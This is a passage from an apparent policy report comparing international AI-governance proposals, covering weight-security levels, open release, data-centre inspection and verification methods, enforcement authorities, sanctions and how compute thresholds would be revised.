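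The EU's Code of Practice is one optional way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the code's security measures depend on a stated "Security Goal" and include protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the code, sets this goal at SL3 for several dangerous abilities. Under METR's framework, a developer has to reach SL3 before it develops a model with such abilities.

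The highest level has its own draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It presents the work of a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading AI companies, and is intended mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research.

The following table combines these documents into a possible set of tiers. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any treaty draft.

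| Illustrative tier | Trigger | Security level | Source of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Less capable than an open-weight model already on the market | None | METR's example framework |
| Middle | Expert guidance that helps novices make chemical or biological weapons; damaging cyberattacks without human help; machine-learning projects that take an expert eight hours | SL3 | METR's example framework (Google DeepMind: SL2 for its first weapons threshold) |
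| Top | Automation of AI research | SL4, then SL5 once it is achievable | Google DeepMind for SL4; Thiergart and colleagues for SL5 |

The sources disagree about how securely to protect models that could help someone build weapons. Google DeepMind's policy acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging because some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but it weighs this against the risk that stricter security would slow innovation. An international scheme should probably require SL3, because a company that picks its own level bears the full cost of security, while a theft could harm people in every country.

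Triggers based on a model's abilities also create a timing problem, which is worse for security than for other duties. A company can add a test or write a report within weeks of discovering that its model is dangerous, but it can't rebuild a data centre that fast. The security level should therefore depend on planned compute or a forecast of the model's abilities, with tests used afterwards to correct it.

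### How close companies are

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few were perhaps starting on SL4. They warned that companies don't publish this information. Anthropic describes itself as highly protected against most attackers, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*.

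Outsiders can't confirm much of this. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that Google DeepMind doesn't specify the measures behind its security levels because it expects them to change substantially. Companies can also rewrite their own policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached their danger thresholds. Those pledges weren't about security levels, but a company could weaken a security commitment the same way unless a licence depended on it.

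RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 yet. The task force wants leading companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

Buildings and chips take the longest. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect the weights even if someone has taken over the host computer or physically attacked the hardware. They point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a company that waits until its model is dangerous will be too late to influence the design.

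RAND and the task force describe the burden of SL5 mainly as lead time and lost productivity. Staff would work on a network with no outside connections. Each protected store of weights would have to stay in one building, and large transfers between buildings would travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this may make training across several sites infeasible. That would help a licensing authority, since a training run in one building is easier to monitor.

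Selling access to a model is also difficult at SL5, and RAND found that companies would need more research before they could do it. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that uses existing technology, but its limited connectivity and fixed software suit national security and emergency services better than a public chatbot. A treaty that required SL5 for all RT-3 models today would in effect ban their commercial release.

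A company that adopted SL5 on its own would fall behind less careful competitors. For this reason, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 unilaterally, although only SL5 would give real assurance. Google DeepMind similarly says the whole field must adopt its SL4 recommendation. This is a good argument for including security in an international agreement, because a duty that applies to every company removes most of the competitive disadvantage.

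Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect a developer's research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods are also worth stealing and are harder to protect, since they exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years of progress could match a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP using about 6 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold where ControlAI's licences and Aguirre's registration begin. Protecting methods at the highest security levels might require restricting researchers' travel and communication.

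### Open release at high tiers

A strict requirement to secure model weights at a high tier effectively bans open release, because a developer can't protect weights from theft while letting anyone download them. METR's example framework states this ban explicitly for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Aguirre's table includes no explicit ban, but an RT-3 developer would be very unlikely to get approval for a security plan that allowed it to publish the weights.

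People who favour open models may object that a rule against theft shouldn't decide by implication whether models can be released openly. They are right that the rule should be explicit. RAND's approach is to decide first whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it, and to protect the weights only if they do. A treaty could set one ability threshold for both open release and the security duty, leaving developers free to publish models in the lowest tiers.

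Another objection is that secrecy won't last. Aguirre agrees that any level of AI ability will probably spread in the long run, because models are useful software, but argues that society doesn't yet have defences against the resulting risks. On this view, security gives society time to build them. A developer could then publish a model years after training it, once vaccines or software fixes had made its most dangerous abilities less useful.

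METR's example framework would automatically lift the duty to protect the weights of any model less capable than an open-weight model already on the market, since a thief could download something better. But this exemption also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most known frontier Chinese models are open-weight. If open models trailed the best closed ones by eight months, each closed model would need protection for only about that long. An agreement that included China could prevent this by applying the same release threshold to all its members, which a purely American or European rule could not do.

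### Foreign inspectors

The upper security levels are meant to keep out agents of capable foreign states, but an international agreement may require a company to admit inspectors from those same states. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If 30 countries each sent five testers, as in the earlier example, the 150 testers alone would exceed the low-tens limit several times over.

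Vetting foreign officials would be very difficult. The SL5 draft requires anyone who enters the most sensitive areas without an escort to follow a two-person rule and hold the highest clearance, which involves interviews with the person and their references. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet even its own staff well enough. An American company would have little chance of vetting a Chinese official to that standard.

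Ordinary outsiders are already a security risk. According to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The group apparently used the model rather than stealing its weights, but the incident shows how one outside account can give access to people the company never approved.

Many inspections would not need access to the weights. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips and learns only whether each chip is busy, not what it is computing. That is enough to look for an unreported training run. Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires more access, but inspectors could work under escort, using software that lets them run tests without copying the model, and two terabytes of weights are too much for anyone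 to memorise.

Inspection conflicts with security more sharply for research secrets than for weights, because an inspector can memorise a training method. The conflict is sharpest under MIRI's agreement, where inspectors read the training code. Mutual recognition between safety institutes would keep foreign inspectors away from the code, if rival governments could accept it.

A security audit can produce a list of a company's weaknesses, which would be very useful to a hostile state. RAND's SL4 measures include keeping sensitive details of the security system secret. Auditors from the developer's own country could do the detailed work and tell foreign governments only which standard they applied and the result. This would offer less assurance than a joint audit, but a joint audit could make theft of the weights more likely.

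Foreign inspectors could also protect against theft of the weights by the developer's own government, which domestic auditors might not report because they would be under pressure to stay silent. A government that took a copy of a licensed model for secret military use would have escaped the agreement. RAND's analysis of attacks by states mostly assumes a foreign state, but it warns that weights are much harder to secure where a country's own intelligence services operate against organisations at home.

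## On-site inspection and monitoring of data centres

Inspectors at a data centre can check a company's reports, safety cases and audit results against the chips, code and staff on site. Without inspections, an authority sees only what the company has put on paper. Inspection is the most intrusive duty in any of the schemes, and it matters most where an agreement would cap development.

### Who visits and what they check

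Inspectors can visit a declared site from time to time, stay there permanently, or arrive at short notice because someone suspects a violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes all three and takes its precedents from arms control. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 highly structured inspections a year, mostly to count and check weapons. An earlier treaty, START I, allowed permanent monitoring of certain facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can carry out challenge inspections.

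At a data centre, the inspectors would:

- match each chip's identifier to the declared inventory, and look for unapproved models and signs of tampering
- add up the speeds of the chips and compare the total with the site's limit in FLOP/s
- read the chips' activity logs to see whether the work fitted its declared purpose and used only licensed code
- go through the records of large training runs
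- check that the required security measures are in place.

Inspectors can count a data centre's chips more easily than they can establish how the chips were used. If they find 10,000 H100s, they know that the site could perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, but not whether it did. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need some kind of activity log to detect an unauthorised run, and today's chips don't keep one that a rival government could trust.

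Wasil and colleagues also propose visits to developers. These would resemble the governance audits in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, but inspectors could also review code and check whether the company keeps the commitments in its safety case. To protect trade secrets, a government could give inspectors enough access to rule out a prohibited run but not enough to see exactly what the company is working on.

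### How MIRI's inspections would work

Under MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, each government has 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility. The government gives the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network links, and updates it at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are, under private ownership. Moving chips requires the technical body's approval and 14 days' notice from the government, so that inspectors can watch. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

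Unless chips were gathered into fewer data centres, the agreement would need a very large staff. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s. Covering one post around the clock takes at least four people, so keeping an American and a Chinese inspector at each of 1,000 sites would take more than 8,000 people, and 20,000 sites would take more than 160,000. The true figures would be lower because most of these data centres don't specialise in AI. The technical body could also order governments to merge sites if there were too many to monitor.

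Some dangerous industries already have permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, which would take about two weeks. Once its government has reported the run, inspectors read the training code at the facility and compare it with a whitelist of approved techniques. The whitelist covers model design, data preparation and generation, how work is divided among chips, and the algorithms that adjust the weights. It doesn't cover prompting or other methods that leave the weights unchanged. If the code contains an unfamiliar technique, the inspectors can refuse the run or demand changes. The technique may also be evidence of banned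 research.

While a run is under way, the technical body can order a pause to that run or to a whole class of similar runs. The draft doesn't define the "worrying" abilities or behaviour that justify a pause, or set a deadline for lifting it. A 30-day pause would triple the length of a two-week run, so developers would presumably want both a definition and a deadline.

Inspectors would also have to monitor chips that aren't supposed to be training anything. MIRI's proposal would let companies keep running existing models, and this would be much of the work at a declared site. If the technical body couldn't tell whether chips were doing permitted work, their owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would have to keep checking that they stayed off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes this as a last resort because the owner loses all the economic value of the chips.

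Military sites are harder to inspect. The agreement allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive facilities, but Scher and colleagues concede that other countries may find this unfair. Barnett warns that some states may refuse to include military data centres at all. A government that refused could fail to reassure its rivals even if it were honest about its civilian chips.

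### Challenge inspections

MIRI's draft relies on challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member government can request one if it has credible information about dangerous AI activity. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve the request by consensus. The country concerned then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected government and the requesting government must both approve the team, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

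The consensus rule is a serious weakness because the draft does not bar council members from voting on their own cases. China and the United States, the two countries that most need to check each other, could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives every member the right to request an inspection of any site on another member's territory. A drafter could at least exclude the suspected country from the vote.

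A veto would still give the other side some information. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues note that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That may be enough to end an agreement, but it doesn't establish whether a violation occurred.

The annual limit on inspections matters less than it seems to, because even 200 would cover only a small share of the buildings that could hold a few hundred chips. Inspectors therefore need good information about where to go, some of which would come from staff. MIRI's draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stops an employee from reporting a violation, and would have governments offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

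*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, includes on-site inspectors and kill-switches that can shut chips down, but no challenge inspections, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. It would also use satellites, aircraft and power records to look for undeclared sites. If these methods revealed a suspicious building in another country, the plan would have no obvious way to get an inspector inside.

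### Inspectors who test the model during training

*Compute Thresholds*, an older proposal that David Dalrymple had posted on the forum LessWrong by July 2023, gives inspectors a larger role during training. It sets two limits on training compute but gives no figures for them. Government or international inspectors must oversee any training run above the "Frontier" threshold while it is happening. Runs above the "Horizon" threshold are forbidden by default.

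The inspectors test the model for dangerous capabilities at various points during training. They can pause the run at any time if the model seems to be becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer can appeal for permission to continue. Dalrymple wants inspectors who have experience of frontier AI but no past or present conflict of interest with the company they oversee. Since a few companies employ most of the people with that experience, an authority might have to assign former OpenAI staff to inspect Google, and vice versa.

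Inspectors would also get a fixed share of the run's compute for their tests, so a developer couldn't claim that it had no chips to spare for safety testing. Dalrymple doesn't suggest a figure, but even 1% would be generous. For a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s, 1% is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a day and a half out of nearly five months. That is enough for a model with 500 billion parameters to produce 500 billion tokens of test answers.

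This design addresses Dalrymple's concern about a "lab leak", an accident during training that a review before release would miss. Whether training pauses depends on the precautions as well as the model, so a well-isolated run could continue with a model that would be too dangerous to train with poor isolation. MIRI's draft also allows a pause, but it doesn't reserve a share of the compute for tests.

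The proposal allows models below the Frontier threshold to be tested after training has finished, provided that their outputs haven't yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems. Live oversight would therefore fit the upper part of a licensing scheme, such as RT-3 or runs above 10^25 FLOP, where there would be few enough runs to give each one its own team.

### What can replace an inspector

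Permanent inspectors are expensive and pose a security risk (see the discussion of weight security). International agencies already rely heavily on equipment instead. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, found that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of treaty partners who inspected each other directly. It recommends continuous monitoring of computing as the main method for AI, with visits as a backup.

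Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and set out six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide substantial evidence by itself:

- security features inside the chips, which record traces of what each chip did
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange so that an analyst can compare it with the declared work
- analog sensors, which measure things like power use
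- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

These layers have to establish that declared work matched its owner's description, and that nobody did a large amount of undeclared work at a known site or elsewhere. Baker and colleagues want secure devices to do much of the analysis, so that inspectors learn whether a run complied without reading the code or data.

Inspectors can check declared work by repeating some of it. Suppose the owner records a training run in 1,000 segments, each beginning with a saved copy of the model. Inspectors choose 60 segments at random and rerun them on computers that both sides trust. If 5% of the segments are false, the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, and the reruns use 6% of the original compute. The same calculation can give slightly different results each time it is run, so inspectors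 would need to know how large a difference to accept.

Rerunning the declared work shows that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which the owner shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. Ten thousand H100s provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 8% of that total, a run of 10^24 needs 0.8%, and a run of 10^22 needs 0.008%.

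The accounting therefore has to be much more precise for a low threshold than for a high one. The 6% margin that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve with strong auditing would be just enough to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP at this site, but not one of 10^24. At a site with 100,000 H100s, each threshold would require a margin one-tenth as large.

Another approach is to make prohibited training impractical. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A link that carries one megabyte a second can send about 250,000 tokens of text each second. Sending one full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take more than two days over the same link, and training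 requires many such exchanges.

A set of 128 H100s can still train a model by itself. At 40% utilisation, it would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24 and just over two days to reach 10^22. The slow links would therefore support the thresholds in ControlAI's and Aguirre's schemes much better than those in MIRI's. The links would become less effective if developers learned to train with less communication.

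The table shows which of these methods were ready in the assessments by Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Scher and colleagues.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips | Size of a declared site | Ready |
| Cameras and seals | Whether anyone has moved or opened the chips | Ready; the IAEA uses both |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Ready, but effectiveness is uncertain |
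| Power and heat sensors | Roughly how much work a site is doing | Meters exist; reliable analysis doesn't |
| Limits on network speed | That separate groups of chips can't easily train together | Probably needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Network taps | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | Needs development |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether the records are true | Needs trusted computers and better tests |
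| Attestation by the chips | Which code ran, and where | Basic features exist; not secure enough against states |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most technical methods need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector who can count the chips in a building doesn't need the chips to report their location. This is a good reason for MIRI to start with people on site and reduce their number later.

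Keep the Future Human, Aguirre's plan, is the only one of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison without on-site inspectors. It relies instead on chips that need remote permission to keep computing. This is much less intrusive if the hardware works, but until it does, an authority that adopted the plan would have no inspectors to fall back on.

The timeline for the hardware is uncertain. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special-purpose hardware. Baker and colleagues add that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these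 technologies. Whichever estimate is right, governments could start training inspectors and keeping records of chips now.

### Sites outside the system

All of these methods apply to data centres that inspectors know about. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined where such a system would fail first. They grouped the policies in their eight proposals under three problems: keeping known sites from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding existing undeclared chips.

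The proposals are strongest on monitoring known sites. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring these sites to be more expensive at low thresholds but still possible, because in the worst case the authority can cut the power to a whole facility. They are also fairly confident about monitoring new chips, because few factories make them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and the number of its lithography machines, which print the circuits.

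The weak point of both Aguirre's plan and Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan is finding existing chips. Neither includes any of the detection policies on Koopmanschap and Barten's list, such as satellite surveillance or whistleblower protection. Al Ramiah and colleagues do propose challenge inspections, but inspectors would have little information about which buildings to inspect.

How hard a data centre is to detect also depends heavily on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, because their cooling equipment is unusual for such small buildings. Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents are much harder to detect because their cooling equipment looks much like that of a hospital or hotel.

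The figure of 10,000 rests on a single open study, in which a computer program classified satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. This shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but four sites are far too few to establish the smallest size that can be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and note that intelligence agencies may do better. But the finding assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

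Scher and colleagues had reached a similar view. They consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

### Which tiers inspection can support

The size of an undetected site matters because it determines how fast its owner could cross each threshold. These times assume 40% utilisation.

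| Site | Detection, if nobody hides it | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Easy | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 H100s | Mostly possible | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Uncertain | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days | 80 years |
| 100 H100s | Poor | 2.9 days | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years |

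A cap of 10^27 FLOP, as in ControlAI's and Aguirre's schemes, is the easiest to verify through inspection. Satellites can usually find any single site large enough to perform that much computation in less than eight years, so inspectors could concentrate on a few hundred large data centres.

An authority could monitor the 10^25 threshold, where ControlAI's training licence and Aguirre's registration begin, but not reliably. A site slightly too small for reliable detection could cross it in little more than a month, and one with 1,000 H100s could do so in under ten months. The authority would need chip registers and information from staff as well as satellites. This may be good enough for a licensing tier, because a company can hardly keep a frontier model secret while selling it to the public. It is less satisfactory for Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban at the same level, because someone who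 breaks a ban has a strong reason to keep the model private.

MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to enforce outside declared sites, because 1,000 H100s could exceed it in a month. The agreement would depend on finding nearly all existing chips when it took effect, which is why MIRI's proposal puts so much emphasis on gathering them. The proposal's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP is enforceable only where inspectors are already present, since even an exempt cluster can reach it within weeks.

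If tiers are based on what a model can do, the authority would need inspectors who can test saved copies of the model during training, as in Dalrymple's proposal, because chip counts and power readings cannot distinguish an RT-2 model from an RT-3 one. Inspecting large sites is no longer enough once a developer finishes a model that is dangerous to run at all. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, far fewer than anyone knows how to detect from outside.

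Better training methods make the same problem worse over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needs a 10,000-chip site today would need only a 1,000-chip site in about two years.

Inspectors could start with the largest data centres, which are the easiest to detect. Scher and colleagues mention a staged version of their agreement in which governments would declare every data centre above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones after that. They worry that the delay would give states more opportunity to set up secret sites. But a country could use its own satellites to confirm other countries' declarations of their largest sites before it let foreign inspectors in.

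## Who decides at each tier and how the thresholds change

Inspectors can find that a company or government has broken the rules, but somebody else has to decide how to respond. Somebody also has to grant licences, approve safety cases and adjust the thresholds as AI improves. The choice of authority matters most at the top tiers, where one lenient regulator could approve a model that endangers other countries.

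### National and international authorities

Aguirre leaves most decisions to national governments. The developer's country registers RT-2 training runs and approves RT-3 plans, while every country where an RT-2 model is used has to approve its safety case. *Keep the Future Human* names no approver for an RT-3 safety case. This gap is surprising because RT-3 is the highest tier at which companies may still sell a model. Aguirre suggests that international agencies might review safety cases, which would fill the gap.

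At RT-4, national authorities no longer decide, because only an international agreement can lift the compute caps. Aguirre's reason is that a company can usually get around a national ban by moving abroad.

Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, divides authority in a similar way. Above 10^21 FLOP, each state regulates its own developers, for example by requiring outside audits. The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, not at the 10^21 FLOP that Scholefield and colleagues give. A future international agency could lift the ban, but only with compelling evidence that the agency could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

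MIRI's agreement involves foreign governments much earlier, since American and Chinese inspectors must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP. The two countries' Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of the technical body, and either country can veto that body's decisions. Other members may join the council's debates by invitation. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement, argue that a small council can act quickly and reflects where AI development takes place. But a country like India or France would accept limits that two other governments could change without its consent.

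| Scheme | Who decides on models below the ban | Who can lift the ban or make exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | National authorities | States, by international agreement |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | National regulators | International agency |
| "Frontier" and "Horizon" thresholds | National or international inspectors | Supermajority of an expert board, plus every party |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | American and Chinese inspectors | Technical body, subject to either country's veto |
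| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National safety institutes | No ban |

Authority therefore tends to move from national to international bodies as the tiers rise. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is an exception, because national safety institutes judge the models at every level and each state enforces the pauses. The institutes also set the compute threshold, but Scholefield and colleagues don't explain what happens if two institutes disagree. If the American institute chose 10^26 FLOP and the British one 10^25, a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need an audit in Britain but not in the United States.

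### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that national regulators license developers and data centres, while an International AI Organization certifies countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country's regulations and its enforcement of them would have to meet a common minimum standard.

Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them. After some lead time, the organisation could require every country to write these restrictions into its own law to stay certified. The restrictions would then apply unless governments agreed not to impose them, which would avoid the common problem of governments having to agree to sanctions each time.

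If a country let its leading company train a model without the required licence and lost its certificate as a result, neither that company nor its domestic competitors could sell access to their models in certified countries. A carmaker that used the unlicensed model to design its cars might lose those export markets too. All these firms would have a reason to press their government to enforce the rules.

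Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, but leaves enforcement to other countries. The US can bar the airlines of a country that falls short, and China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the organisation's standards. Trager and colleagues also cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

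AI is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control, and an import ban would do little about a model that anyone can download. Other countries may also be tempted to overlook violations by the United States or China, because if either lost its certificate, they would have to give up many of the world's leading AI products.

Certification gives foreign officials fewer opportunities to learn trade secrets than MIRI's scheme does, because domestic regulators deal with the companies. But other countries then depend on a regulator's honesty about models they can't examine themselves. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues expect to take longer to regulate.

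### Sanctions

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* has the longest list of penalties against companies. A national regulator could halt a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a licence, have teams dismissed and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, it could dissolve the company and auction its assets. The regulator could also order the company to delete a model, though this works only if no copies have left the company.

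Aguirre relies more on courts. A judge could order a company to stop training or running a model that endangers the public. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre wants personal liability because lawsuits take years and usually end in fines that hardly affect such large companies. If chips needed regular remote permission to keep computing, an authority could also stop a run by withholding that permission, even if the developer had never applied for a licence.

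Governments need practice using these powers. Miotti and Wasil's treaty requires states to test emergency plans regularly, for example by showing that they can stop a training run as it crosses the cap or cut off access to a dangerous model that is already on sale.

The usual sanction against countries is the loss of chips. Aguirre's plan would restrict exports to countries that stay outside the agreement and give members technical help. The council in MIRI's plan could demand extra monitoring, make a member give up its AI hardware, or call for economic sanctions. If those failed, members could sabotage a project by hacking it, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A country that left the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

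These sanctions are least convincing against the council's own members. A finding of a violation appears to need the same consensus as a challenge inspection, so either country could block a finding against itself. Each could still act alone on credible evidence, and the council would review the action afterwards. Enforcement between the two would then depend on threats between nuclear powers, which is roughly what an agreement should prevent.

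The procedure may also be too slow. A member accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. In that time, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 17 times MIRI's cap.

### The objection about China

ControlAI's plan assumes that national regulators will be independent of politicians. A critic who examined the plan in light of Chinese politics thinks this assumption is unsafe. Chinese regulators work under the Communist Party and the government, and may face pressure to protect a company that both consider important. They might begin by under-reporting one training run or accepting one weak test, and end up complicit in a serious violation.

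Local officials are a separate problem because their careers depend on growth and investment. The critic compares a local AI company to heavy industry in Hebei and Shandong, where local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors during China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

The critic's main answer is to require regulators to be competent and open to checks, rather than rely on their independence. China's civil nuclear industry is a precedent. Its regulators belong to Party-led ministries but work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and by most accounts the arrangement is successful. A treaty could also provide for central inspection teams that bypass local officials. International staff might get access to local sites by supplying equipment and training.

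These answers seem good enough if the central government wants the treaty to work. The pollution case supports them, since enforcement improved once Beijing took charge. They don't help if the central government changes its mind, which the critic considers an immediate risk. As China makes more of its own advanced chips, a threat to cut off its chip supply becomes less effective. The critic therefore wants the treaty to include benefits from the start, such as market access, senior roles in joint projects and a share of the profits from safe AI.

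This objection applies more strongly to Aguirre's proposal than to MIRI's, because only an RT-3 developer's own government approves the developer's plan before training. MIRI's proposal puts foreign inspectors on site and doesn't need an independent Chinese regulator. The objection also applies to the United States, where a regulator might hesitate to stop a leading American company and the White House keeps its rules for testing models secret.

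### Rules for changing the thresholds

An authority that can't adjust its thresholds will soon be regulating the wrong models. Every scheme allows thresholds to change, but the schemes differ in who can change them and in what happens if nobody does.

| Scheme | Who changes the thresholds | When | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Conference of states, later an agency | Review at least once a year | No change |
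| Aguirre | Governments, later an agency with the member states | As needed | No change |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Head of the technical body for 30 days, then the council | At any time | Emergency changes lapse |
| "Frontier" and "Horizon" thresholds | Fixed schedule upwards; expert vote downwards | Daily upwards; quickly downwards after a discovery | Thresholds rise |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Safety institutes | Not specified | No change |

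Miotti and Wasil expect their thresholds to fall, because better algorithms and prompting techniques will let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. But the treaty's articles on reviews don't include a voting rule, so it is unclear whether a single country could block a reduction.

Aguirre's international agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could prove that their systems were safe. The agency and the member states would agree on the limits, which would then become law in each state. Aguirre doesn't specify whether the agency could act if a member objected. A company close to the cap would have a strong incentive to ask its government to object.

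MIRI's technical body would have better evidence than most such bodies because it could test models trained in the monitored band to see what a given amount of compute can achieve. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues point out that the need for consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. It also makes the agreement hard to tighten, since either the United States or China could let an emergency reduction expire.

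The older proposal with "Frontier" and "Horizon" thresholds would raise both slightly every day, on a published schedule. The gradual increase is meant to avoid the sudden jump in AI capabilities that could follow the end of a pause. A neutral international board of experts could vote, through a fast formal process, to lower the thresholds after a discovery that made training more efficient.

The proposal gives no rate of increase. If the thresholds doubled every year (about 0.19% a day) and better methods made each operation six times as productive over the same year, the strongest permitted model would improve as much as if its developer had used 12 times the compute with the old methods. The board would have to vote for a large cut in the thresholds every year to keep up with ordinary progress.

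### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

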